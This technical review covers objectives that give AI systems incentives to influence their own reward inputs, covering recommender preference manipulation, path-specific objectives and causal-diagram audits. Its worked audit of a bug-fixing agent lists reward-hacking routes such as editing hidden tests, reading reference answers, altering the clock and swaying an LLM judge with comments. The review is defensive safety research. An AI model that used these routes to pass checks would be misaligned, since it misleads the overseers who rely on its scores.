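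To decide whether a system has influenced someone, Carroll and colleagues compare how the person's preferences develop with how they would have developed had the system done nothing. A policy leaves the preferences uninfluenced only if

P(θ(0), …, θ(H−1) | policy) = P(θ(0), …, θ(H−1) | no action),

where H is the number of steps. Preferences can still change, as long as they change in the way they would have anyway. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy breaks this equality. This test is broader than the path rule for causal diagrams, because it also counts influence that is only a side effect. It also differs from the test for riggable learning, which concerns what an agent learns about its reward and not changes in a person.

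They then compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Which preferences judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores any earlier objection to the influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock preferences in, or still push them elsewhere |
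| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on the natural course, and can still cause influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, with any influence on them forbidden | Often allows nothing except inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no regard for later steps | Still permits influence that pays immediately |
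| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and it can still cause influence |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often allows nothing except inaction |

A system that judges outcomes by Bob's initial preferences gains nothing by making him easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one and to pull him back if he changes his mind. A system with the same objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would dislike the life. The system encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

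Changing how far ahead the system optimizes doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next step has no incentive to convert Bob, but it may show clickbait, which gets clicks now but reduces trust later. A longer horizon accounts for the lost trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but it also gives the system time to benefit from converting Bob.

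ParetoUD, one of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues propose, is meant to allow only influence that is clearly desirable. The person's expected reward must be at least as high with the system as without it, according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this requirement, ParetoUD selects one that cannot be improved on according to some of those preferences without doing worse according to others. This could permit a tutor to change a student if all the student's possible selves approved. Bob's original self objects to any exposure to conspiracy theories, so the only acceptable policy in his case is for the system to do nothing.

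These examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The baseline is also hard to define. A recommender has to show something, so somebody must decide whether "no action" means an empty page, a random selection or the newest posts first. The same system could count as influencing its users relative to one of these baselines but not another.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes evaluating a new recommender before deployment by comparing the preference shifts it would cause with what would have happened without it. The shifts are forecast by a model of how users' preferences change, trained on records of past interactions. The experiments used simulated users. With real users, most of the available records would come from people who were already using some recommender, so it would be hard to estimate how their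 preferences would have changed without one.

### Ignoring gains made through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid specifying which preferences are good. They separate out a "delicate" part of the state, such as a user's preferences, which is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. They then train the agent to ignore any benefit from its influence on that part.

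Suppose a user clicks on sports stories 50% of the time and on celebrity gossip 30% of the time, but seeing one gossip story raises the gossip rate to 80%. Over two recommendations, gossip gets an average of 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 clicks and sports gets 1, so an ordinary system learns to recommend gossip. A path-specific objective can score recommendations as if the user's tastes stayed at their starting values. Two gossip stories then count for only 0.6 clicks, so the system recommends sports.

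In general, let a be the action under consideration, ā a default action and Z the delicate state. The agent scores a by its ordinary effects, but with Z set to the value it would have had under ā. The causal diagram for this objective has no path from the decision to Z, so the agent has no incentive to control Z.

The designer still has to estimate how Z would have developed. The most principled option is to simulate a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, the designer can write a rule for how Z normally changes or hold Z at its starting value. Several remedies for reward tampering, including decoupled approval, counterfactual reward functions and current-RF optimisation, also score the agent using a substitute for the variable it could corrupt.

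A path-specific agent can still respond to changes in the delicate state that it did not deliberately cause. In a small test environment, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short way, while a path-specific agent takes the long way. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short way.

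Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated readers' interests as delicate but let the system build loyalty by giving good recommendations. All three ways of estimating the natural course slowed the drift in interests without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. Swapping learners between environments reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning, but it later improved accuracy and so caused more drift.

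None of the methods stopped the drift. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender speeds up the drift by showing people the same topics more often, even if it has no incentive to cause drift. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the side effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because such preferences already withstand competing pressures, but they cannot prove this.

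The objective is also hard to measure. Calculating it directly requires knowing what would happen if an action had its usual effects on everything except the user's tastes, which would develop as though the action had never occurred. No experiment can produce both conditions at once, and beyond a single step, experiments can't reveal the answer without further assumptions. A simulator can calculate the objective, but a live platform would have to approximate it.

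### Evidence from deployed recommenders

The simulations assume that recommendations change tastes, which experiments on real users can test. The clearest recent evidence that a deployed system influences opinions comes from the social network X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. The table compares users who had to switch feeds with users who stayed on the same one.

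| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on (points) | Effect of switching it off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. People kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, which helps explain why switching it off had no comparable effect. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from switching their algorithms off, but the X result means such a test can miss influence that has already happened. For the same reason, putting a long-time user on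 a chronological feed doesn't recreate the "no action" baseline that Carroll and colleagues' definition requires.

The experiment found no significant effect on party identification or on hostility between supporters of the two parties, and it tested only X's algorithm as it was in 2023. But the feed changed opinions on particular issues within weeks, which is evidence against assuming that such opinions are stable.

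A different experiment on X did affect hostility. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up for some people and down for others. People who saw more of these posts felt cooler towards the opposing party, and people who saw fewer felt warmer. Northeastern University gives the average effect as about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Only one of the experiments may have found this effect because the researchers in this one chose the posts for their hostility, whereas Gauthier and colleagues tested the platform's own ranking.

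Experiments with YouTube videos found much smaller effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, described in the preprint *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), participants chose videos about gun control or the minimum wage from either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant changed what people watched but barely affected their opinions. Participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the results are weak evidence about months of use. According to the preprint, they don't rule out long-term effects or effects on especially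 susceptible people.

These political experiments test whether a feed can change users' opinions, not whether the change raises the system's score. Engagement rose when Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm on, but their results don't establish that making users more conservative contributed to the rise. The feed could have been more engaging for other reasons.

Evidence about tastes in entertainment is harder to interpret. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix users. For 60 days, some users had a frozen recommender while others received every improvement made to it. The improvements increased viewing and moved it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. This result could be consistent with the simulations, in which tastes became narrower, because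 viewing can spread across more titles overall while each person's choices narrow. The experiment also measured what people watched, not what they had come to like. The researchers explain the result with a model in which tastes are fixed and the system gets better at identifying them.

A campaign on a short-video platform is a clear example of a system changing its own future data. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied what happened when the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. Late-night use by that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Engagement stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

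Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, so it had little data from which to learn that they liked it. The campaign, which the platform had designed as a message to users, supplied that data, and the recommender responded by showing more related videos. On this account, the users' tastes never changed, but the assumption of fixed data still failed because the platform's choice of videos determined what its algorithm later learned.

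*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people discover what they value through experience, so a platform that controls what they encounter also affects which tastes they discover. If someone watches more documentaries after a recommender promotes them, the recommender may have changed that person's taste or revealed one that was already there, and the viewing figures would look the same either way.

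People also change their behaviour when they think an algorithm is learning from it. In a music-listening experiment, *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that small changes in what participants were told about the data being tracked greatly changed how they listened, even though the algorithm was the same. A user might skip a song they like so that the algorithm doesn't recommend more like it. A change in clicks or listening time is therefore weak evidence of a change in taste.

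Large platforms could separate these explanations better than outside researchers can. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Netflix randomly promoted particular kinds of title for five weeks to measure how viewing shifts between titles, with about a million users in each of eight groups. If researchers later offered all the groups the same choices, outside their personalised feeds, they could see whether the promotion had a lasting effect on what people chose. They would still need to find out whether people had discovered an existing taste or acquired a new one.

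## Auditing an objective with a causal diagram

Most of the exploits described so far were discovered only after a system had used them. A causal influence diagram lets a designer look for exploits before training starts. The designer lists what the score depends on, works out which of those things the agent can affect, and looks for ways the agent could get a high score without doing the task.

### What counts as an incentive

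In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give an exact definition of an instrumental control incentive, the reason an agent can have to influence a variable. Let D be the agent's decision, X the variable in question and U the utility, and suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Now imagine that X takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the actual decision keeps all its other effects. Call the resulting utility U(X_d). The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, there is some d for which

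E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o],

where o is what the agent has observed when it decides.

In the first section's ten-hour example, an hour of work adds 1 point and an hour spent influencing the grader adds k. At k = 3, the agent spends all its time on the grader and scores 30. If it still did so but the grader's leniency were zero, as it would be after ten hours of work, the score would be 0. The two scores differ, so the agent has an incentive to control the grader.

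At k = 0.9, the agent does best by working for all ten hours and scoring 10. But if it worked all ten hours and leniency took the value that ten hours of influence would have produced, the score would be 10 + 9 = 19. By this definition, the agent therefore has an incentive to control the grader, even though its best policy is to leave the grader alone. The definition covers any variable through which the decision could change the utility, even if using that variable would lose the agent more utility than it gains.

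An agent can have a side effect without having an incentive to control it. For example, a coding agent's test runs use electricity, but the agent has no incentive to control the electricity bill if the bill doesn't affect its score.

### The path rule and its proof

Everitt and colleagues prove that in a diagram with one decision, D, an incentive on X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node.

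To prove that the path is necessary, suppose it is missing. Then either no path runs from D to X, or none runs from X to the utility. In the first case, changing the decision does not change X. In the second, changing X does not change the utility. Either way, U(X_d) equals U, so there is no incentive.

One example is enough to prove that a path makes an incentive possible. Suppose the decision is 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If X took the value it would have had under a decision of 0, every later variable on the path would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0. The two utilities differ, so there is an incentive.

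The first half of the proof holds for every system with the given arrows, but the second half constructs only one system. If the diagram is correct, a missing path therefore proves that there is no incentive, while a path shows only that there might be one, which the designer can then check for. Suppose a coding agent could shift the recorded time by up to a minute in either direction, but the limit is ten minutes and every program it might write finishes within a second. A path runs from the agent's decision through the clock to the score, but the agent has no incentive to change the clock because no change it can make would affect the score.

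### Controlling a variable and knowing it

An agent can also benefit from knowing something it cannot change. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) explains that an earlier definition of incentives included anything an agent would benefit from controlling. Under that definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it cannot do so. The newer definition excludes this case because it only includes variables that the agent's decision affects.

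A variable has value of information if the agent could expect higher utility by observing it before deciding. To check for this, the auditor adds a dotted arrow from the variable to the decision, then asks whether the agent would learn anything useful about its utility from the variable that it can't learn from its other observations. The check applies only to variables the decision can't affect, because otherwise the new arrow would create a loop.

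If a coding agent can read its hidden tests but not change them, no path runs from its decision to the tests, so the path rule doesn't flag a problem. Knowing the tests is still useful to the agent, because it could write a program that handles only the tested cases. An audit therefore has to check who can read each input to the score as well as who can change it.

### Auditing a coding agent

Suppose a company trains an agent to fix bugs. In each episode, the agent receives a software project and a bug report, and edits the code. A scoring program then runs hidden tests, which compare the repaired program's output with reference answers, and checks that the run took no more than 60 seconds. Another language model, the judge, rates how readable the changes are. The score is

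T × L + 0.2J,

where T is the share of tests passed, L is 1 if the recorded time is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and J is the judge's rating from 0 to 1.

The designer's diagram would probably have three routes from the agent's decision to the score, through correct code, fast code and readable code. The audit works backwards from the score. T depends on the tests and the reference answers, L on the clock and J on the judge. All three may also depend on what the last reset restored.

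Next, the auditor uses the agent's actual permissions to find out who or what can change each input. In this example, the repaired program runs on the same computer and under the same user account as the scoring program.

| Input | Who or what can change it | Route that bypasses the work | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Their author, the agent's program | Decision → test files → T | Isolate: score with a clean copy stored elsewhere |
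| Reference answers | Their author, the agent's program (which can also read them) | Reference answers → program's output → T | Isolate: compare outputs on another computer |
| Clock | The operating system, the agent's program | Decision → clock → L | Isolate: time the run from outside |
| State after a reset | The reset script, earlier episodes | Earlier decision → leftover files → T | Isolate: rebuild everything from a fixed copy |
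| Judge's rating | The judge's developer, any text in the code | Decision → persuasive comments → J | Change the objective, or accept and monitor |

Isolating an input removes the arrow from the decision to the input, and changing the objective can remove the arrow from the input to the score. Either change breaks the path from the decision to the score, but accepting and monitoring the path leaves it in place. Isolation is usually the first thing to try for files and clocks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), which studies a remedy applied to a model's internal representations, acknowledges that restricting an agent's permissions on the tests is generally simpler.

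The reference answers can be leaked as well as tampered with, so making the file read-only is not enough. The scoring program should send the repaired program only the test inputs and compare the outputs somewhere the repaired program can't reach.

Files left over from one episode can affect the next. If training rewards each episode separately, these files can't affect the score of the episode that produced them, so under the path rule the agent has no incentive to leave them. But a later agent could still read and use them, and a procedure that compares agents over many episodes could favour those that leave useful files, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Rebuilding everything from a fixed copy between episodes solves both problems.

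The judge is harder to isolate because it has to read the code. It can do harm despite its small weight, since an agent that passes 60% of the tests could gain 0.1 either by passing another 10% or by manipulating the judge into raising its rating from 0.5 to 1. Deleting comments before the judge reads the code closes the most obvious route, but variable names can also sway the rating, and they are part of what makes code readable. It is safer to remove J from the training score and use it only for reports. If the company wants to reward readable code, it has to accept this path and have people regularly re-rate a sample of the code that the judge rated highest.

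Those checks should not feed into the training reward, because they would then become another input to audit. Ward and colleagues extend this point to tools that interpret a model's internal activity. If the feedback depends on such a tool's output, the model can have an incentive to obscure that activity.

A program can also pass every test and still fail on other inputs, a route the table does not show. To show it, the auditor can split the program's behaviour into two nodes, one for tested inputs and one for all others, and draw an arrow to the score only from the first. The task is badly described, but no exogeneity assumption is false, so the company needs more or better tests, and isolation won't help. Farquhar and colleagues note a similar gap in MONA, their method of optimising one step at a time. In their test-writing task, an agent could still use a single step to recognise the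 expected test cases and return the right outputs without solving the problem.

After choosing the responses, the auditor should redraw the diagram, because a repair can add arrows. For example, an outside timer needs a signal that the program has finished. If that signal is a message from the program, the program can send it early and continue working. Stopping the timer only when the complete output has arrived prevents this.

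### What the drawing can miss

The path rule flags both weak and strong paths. An agent that runs code on the scoring computer may be able to affect the computer's temperature, free memory and network traffic, and each of these might slightly change the recorded time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives. The auditor has to estimate the possible gain separately, as in the calculation for the judge.

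A more serious problem is that the auditor may leave out the same arrow as the designer. Everitt and colleagues' own work may contain an example. To stop a recommender from changing users' opinions to get more clicks, they proposed rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. With this reward, their diagram has no path from the recommended posts through the user's changed opinions to the reward. They added in the text that the predictions must describe the original user and exclude the effects of earlier posts.

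*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the diagram looks the same if that condition fails. Companies commonly build such models from past clicks, so the way posts change people affects the click data, then the predictions, and then what the recommender learns to show. The recommender may therefore adapt to how its posts change people's opinions, even though the diagram shows no path through those opinions.

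The theorem is also hard to apply to agents that make many decisions, because it covers only one. An auditor can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision, but then anything the agent could affect at any step counts as downstream, and the rule may flag almost every input. Alternatively, the auditor can analyse one step at a time with the agent's later behaviour held fixed, but the result then depends on that behaviour. For example, editing a test file at step 5 matters only if the agent doesn't restore the file at step 6. The arrows can also change during a task, as when an agent gains a new permission, and Everitt and colleagues say this is hard to express in a causal diagram.

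An auditor can also go wrong by analysing one part of a system alone. In an "actor-critic" system, the critic predicts the reward for each action and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. Kenton and colleagues show that if a diagram treats only the critic as a decision-maker, the critic has no incentive to influence the reward, because its aim is to predict accurately. But the actor and critic together do act to raise the reward, and a diagram that treats them as one decision-maker shows this incentive. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with the first causal diagrams for several decision-makers. In 2022, however, Kenton and colleagues wrote that a suitable definition of incentives for such systems still had to be developed.

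Everitt and colleagues reply that designers often know the causal relations because they built the agent and its objective. This is persuasive for file permissions and scoring formulas, but less so for how people react to posts. The recommender case suggests a better defence. The diagram showed Everitt and colleagues' assumption as a missing arrow, so other researchers could question it, and Everitt was among those who did. An unwritten assumption is much harder to criticise. Drawing a diagram therefore helps most when someone other than the designer draws a second one from the system's actual permissions and compares the two. Any arrow that appears in only one diagram needs investigating.

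### Deriving a diagram from experiments

*Discovering Agents* proposes using experiments to determine the arrows. Its simplest example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right and moves the way it chose 75% of the time, but otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

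0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 for choosing left. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse time to learn this, the mouse should switch. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy in this way if its actions influenced the world differently.

More experiments can distinguish the mouse's goal from its means. If the experimenter gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer responds to changes in how slippery the ice is. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

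These experiments change what Kenton and colleagues call mechanisms, the rules that determine how one variable depends on others. Their procedure treats each mechanism as a variable too. To test for an arrow between two variables, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, changes one, and checks whether the other changes. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under several assumptions, including that the agents act optimally and that the experimenter can impose any rule on any variable.

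Most trained AI systems have to be retrained to adapt to a new rule. The company in the worked audit could train one copy of its agent with a clock that the agent's program can alter, and another with an outside timer that is unaffected by any such alteration. If only the first copy learns to alter the clock, that is good evidence that training is responding to the clock's effect on the score, whereas a path in a diagram could show only that such a response was possible.

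Mapping the whole system this way would mean trying every combination of settings. With six variables and six mechanisms, each with only two settings, that takes 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 experiments, many of which would require retraining. Kenton and colleagues mention faster algorithms, though these usually involve a trade-off between speed and the assumptions they need.

The modeller still has to choose the variables. If the company forgot to list the clock, an experiment could reveal an unexplained route by showing that the decision affects the score when every listed variable is fixed. This would work only if one of the tested decisions altered the clock. The researchers whose evolved circuits depended on a nearby soldering iron would have had little reason to list it in advance.

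The results can also depend on how the modeller describes the system. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. The paper also says that the algorithm is theoretical and can't be applied in practice. The retraining comparison for the clock avoids part of this objection, because it tests one suspected influence and doesn't require deciding what counts as an agent.

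### Uses with language models

Published audits of this kind seem rare for language models. Farquhar and colleagues' analysis of MONA comes closest, because it applies the path rule to a training method that they also tested on language models. They caution that a model may still carry out multi-step exploits for other reasons after the incentive is removed from the training objective. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) cites the work on incentive diagrams as "descriptive" and develops a different framework for rewarding personal AI assistants.

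*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025) has language models draw the diagrams themselves. Before starting a task, the model uses a software library called PyCID to build a diagram of its possible actions and their consequences. The diagram then becomes part of the model's prompt, and the model can revise it as it gets more information. On 4,050 tests involving harmful code, GPT-4o refused 46.9% of the time with this method, compared with 30.8% with a prompt that told it to put safety first. With the method, some models completed fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask for consent before reading messages.

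GPT-4o is now an old model, and these diagrams describe the risks of a user's task, not the inputs to a training score. The method automatically checks diagrams for loops and disconnected parts, but a diagram with a missing arrow can still pass, so automatically drawn diagrams still need to be compared with the real system.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses diagrams to study whether training can make an AI system report its beliefs honestly. In its example, a system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward. A system that reports its best guess about sunshine and one that reports whatever the evaluators would judge to be true can both earn full reward throughout training. Friedl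 and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

An audit of the training objective therefore can't establish whether the company's coding agent has learned to fix bugs or to produce whatever the scoring program accepts, even if the company isolates every input to the agent's score.

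*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tests whether an incentive changes what language-model agents do. The benchmark gives an agent a task with an official workflow, and leaves signs of a tempting shortcut in logs, notes and schedules. Two versions of the task permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one of them. If agents take the shortcut more often when it helps, its usefulness is influencing their behaviour. If they take it equally often in both versions, its usefulness does not explain why they take it.

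## Testing from data whether actions affect a variable

An auditor can use a causal diagram to decide which influences to test for, but must still find out whether those influences exist. One way is to record an agent's actions and what happens next, then check whether the actions help predict the variable in question. Reinforcement learning researchers developed tests like this to make learning faster, rather than for auditing.

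*Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) gives the example of a mobile-phone network. A program adjusts the signal threshold at which phones can switch to another frequency band, and its reward falls as more users have low bandwidth. Demand also changes with news, special events and traffic accidents, so the reward can drop just after a good adjustment. The program therefore needs many trials to learn that the adjustment helped.

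### The condition for an exogenous variable

Let x be the part of the state that might be exogenous, e the rest of the state and a the action, with a prime marking the value at the next step. Then x is exogenous if

P(x′ | x, e, a) = P(x′ | x).

In other words, given the current x, neither the action nor the rest of the state helps predict the next x.

The condition includes e because influence can be indirect. Suppose an agent writes a file at one step, and the file makes the grader more lenient at the next. The action doesn't predict the grader's leniency one step later, but the presence of the file does. A test that looked only at the action would wrongly classify the leniency as exogenous. Trimponias and Dietterich (2023) describe this failure in general terms in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards*. Two of their algorithms use this action-only test to find candidates,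 but check each one against the full condition before accepting it.

The paper proves that a variable is exogenous in the causal sense exactly when the causal graph has no directed path to it from an action. The graph is usually unknown, so the paper estimates the probabilities from data instead. According to the paper, these estimates are enough to speed up learning, even without proof that the causal model is correct. An auditor, however, needs to know whether actions affect the variable.

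### Removing the reward that actions can't affect

The method of Dietterich and colleagues has four steps:

1. The agent trains normally for a while, and the researchers record each state, action, reward and next state.
2. An algorithm searches for the largest part of the state that meets the condition. The measured variables may mix exogenous and endogenous quantities, so it searches over weighted sums of them. It accepts a candidate if a measure of the remaining correlation is below 0.05.
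3. A regression predicts the reward from x alone.
4. The researchers subtract this prediction from the reward, and the agent trains on what is left.

The method assumes that the reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends only on x and one that can depend on everything. If x is truly exogenous, no policy can change the first part, so removing it doesn't change which policy is best. The agent still observes x, because the phone network should respond to crowds even though it can't control them.

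Removing the exogenous part of the reward speeds up learning because the reward becomes less noisy. In the bound that Dietterich and colleagues use, the number of trials needed to estimate a policy's value is proportional to the variance of its total reward. If the exogenous part has a variance of 9, the rest has a variance of 1 and the two are uncorrelated, removing the exogenous part reduces the number of trials to a tenth. But removal can slow learning if the two parts tend to cancel out. In a small problem the researchers built with this property, an agent that received the true endogenous reward learned more slowly than one that received the full reward.

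They tested the method on a simulator of the phone network, which they built from five days of data on 105 cells. Agents trained on the reduced reward converged in 165 steps. By then, an agent trained on the full reward had made 73% of the same improvement and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

### The largest exogenous part

Trimponias and Dietterich prove that every problem of this kind has a unique largest exogenous part. If two sets of variables each meet the condition, their union does too, so two different largest sets would combine into a larger one, which is a contradiction.

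However, a subset of an exogenous set may fail the condition. Suppose the state includes the rainfall upstream and the level of a river, and the agent can affect neither. Rainfall passes alone and the two variables pass together, but the river level fails alone because rainfall is then part of e and helps predict it. An auditor who tested one variable at a time could wrongly conclude that the agent influences the river. One of their algorithms therefore starts with the whole state and removes one dimension at a time until the remaining set passes.

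In their largest experiment with a single action, the state had 25 exogenous and 25 endogenous variables, which the researchers mixed together before showing them to the agent. The action added the same amount to every endogenous variable. Agents using the method performed well after about 40 policy updates. Ordinary training was still far behind after 65, and a linear extrapolation suggested that it would need 132.

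The algorithms found about 49 exogenous dimensions instead of the 25 that the researchers had intended, so the researchers had misjudged what the agent could affect in the environment they designed. Trimponias and Dietterich explain that a single action can move the state in only one direction. If an action adds the same amount to two variables, for example, their difference stays the same. The 25 variables that the action affects have 24 independent differences, which together with the 25 intended dimensions make 49.

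Their explanation covers only the immediate effect of an action. In their equations, each endogenous variable's next value depends on a different mixture of the current values, so an equal increase in these variables at one step generally becomes unequal at the next. If one variable keeps 60% of an increase of 1 and another keeps 40%, their difference changes by 0.2. The extra dimensions are therefore not strictly exogenous, though the effect was presumably too weak to exceed the test's tolerance. Ignoring a weak influence does little harm when the aim is faster learning, but an agent could exploit such an influence by repeating the action.

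The result can also depend heavily on the tolerance. In a ten-dimensional problem with nonlinear dynamics, one algorithm found an average of 3.6 exogenous dimensions with a tolerance of 0.05 and 9 with a tolerance of 0.1. The agent also learned better with the higher tolerance, which gave the researchers a reason to prefer it. An auditor who wants to know whether an influence exists can't choose the tolerance by how well the agent learns.

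Correlation can also miss strong influences. Suppose the action is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a variable rises by 1 after −1 or 1 and stays the same after 0. The action completely determines the change, but the correlation between the two is zero.

### From faster learning to auditing

None of these papers proposes using its method to check whether an objective falsely assumes that a variable is exogenous. That use is an inference, and a mistake has different consequences there than in the uses the papers propose.

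In the ten-hour example, the score is w + v, where w is the hours of work and v is the grader's leniency. Suppose the method wrongly classified v as exogenous and the regression correctly learned that each point of leniency adds a point to the score. Subtracting v would leave w, so the agent would do best by working all 10 hours. The mistake would remove the incentive to influence the grader, much as a path-specific objective does on purpose. This protection would be unreliable because the regression would have to stay accurate at levels of leniency the agent had not yet produced.

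*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) studies a narrower setting, in which exogenous factors don't affect the reward. Its example is a person walking along a forest trail while birds fly overhead. The birds' movements follow a pattern over time, but the walker can ignore them. An algorithm that ignores such factors can need far less data. With 100 factors that each take two values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, but if the agent controls only three of the factors, there are 2³ = 8 combinations to learn about.

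This setting allows only factors the agent can control to affect the reward. It therefore excludes the variables that matter most in an audit, such as a clock or a grader's leniency, which affect the score whether or not the agent can influence them.

Like the work of Maran and colleagues, *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* assumes a split between variables that actions affect and variables they don't, then studies whether a learner can do without exploration. A learner that never explores will seldom try the unusual actions that could reveal a mistake in the split.

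### Influence that random data miss

Suppose an episode has five steps, and the agent chooses one of four actions at each. Only one of the 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences makes the grader more lenient, and nothing else affects the grader. A random policy finds that sequence once in 1,024 episodes on average.

By default, Trimponias and Dietterich collected 3,000 steps of data before running their test, the equivalent of 600 of these episodes. The probability that 600 random episodes never include the sequence is

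(1,023/1,024)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.56.

The grader's leniency would therefore probably never change in the data, so it would appear exogenous. It would take about 3,070 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing the sequence once, and a single occurrence could easily look like noise. With ten steps instead of five, there would be more than a million sequences.

A stronger optimiser would find the five-step sequence much more easily. Even random choices would produce it about 977 times in a million training episodes, and an agent that learned from the reward could start repeating it after the first few. A coding agent that could read the grader's program might work out the sequence without trial and error. The data are evidence only of what the policy that produced them influenced.

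This example does not contradict Trimponias and Dietterich's guarantee, which assumes that the exploring policy has some chance of taking each action in every state and visits every state infinitely often. A random policy would eventually satisfy this, but 600 episodes are not enough.

Efroni and colleagues identify the same difficulty, that an action may have a large effect only in a state that takes deliberate planning to reach. In the example, this is the state after four correct actions, which a random policy reaches on average once in 256 episodes. They conclude that an algorithm can't simply test for influence first and explore afterwards.

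They also point out that certifying a factor as exogenous can take an impractical amount of data if an action's effect on it is small enough. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups takes about 1,600 episodes in each group, and detecting a hundredth takes about 160,000.

### Randomising the actions

Recorded data can also suggest an influence that doesn't exist. Suppose a coding agent runs more tests in the afternoon, when other users slow down the server. Its actions would then help predict the server's speed even if they had no effect on it, because both depend on the time of day. Choosing the actions at random removes their dependence on the time of day.

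*Discovering What You Can Control* (Liu, Cheng and Bogdan, 2026) uses this idea to find which variables a simulated robot controls. The researchers record 80 runs under a simple policy with smooth, wave-like actions and 80 in which every action is random. For each variable, they measure the average size of its changes over 1, 5 and 10 steps, then test whether this differs between the two groups. Each run lasts 200 steps, so the method uses 32,000 steps in total.

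The experiment testing this method added 12 variables that the robot couldn't affect and a hidden process that influenced both these variables and the robot's actions. The table compares the method with two that use only recorded behaviour. One ranks variables by how much information they share with the actions, and the other by how much they help a neural network work out which action the robot took. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a method misses controllable variables or includes uncontrollable ones.

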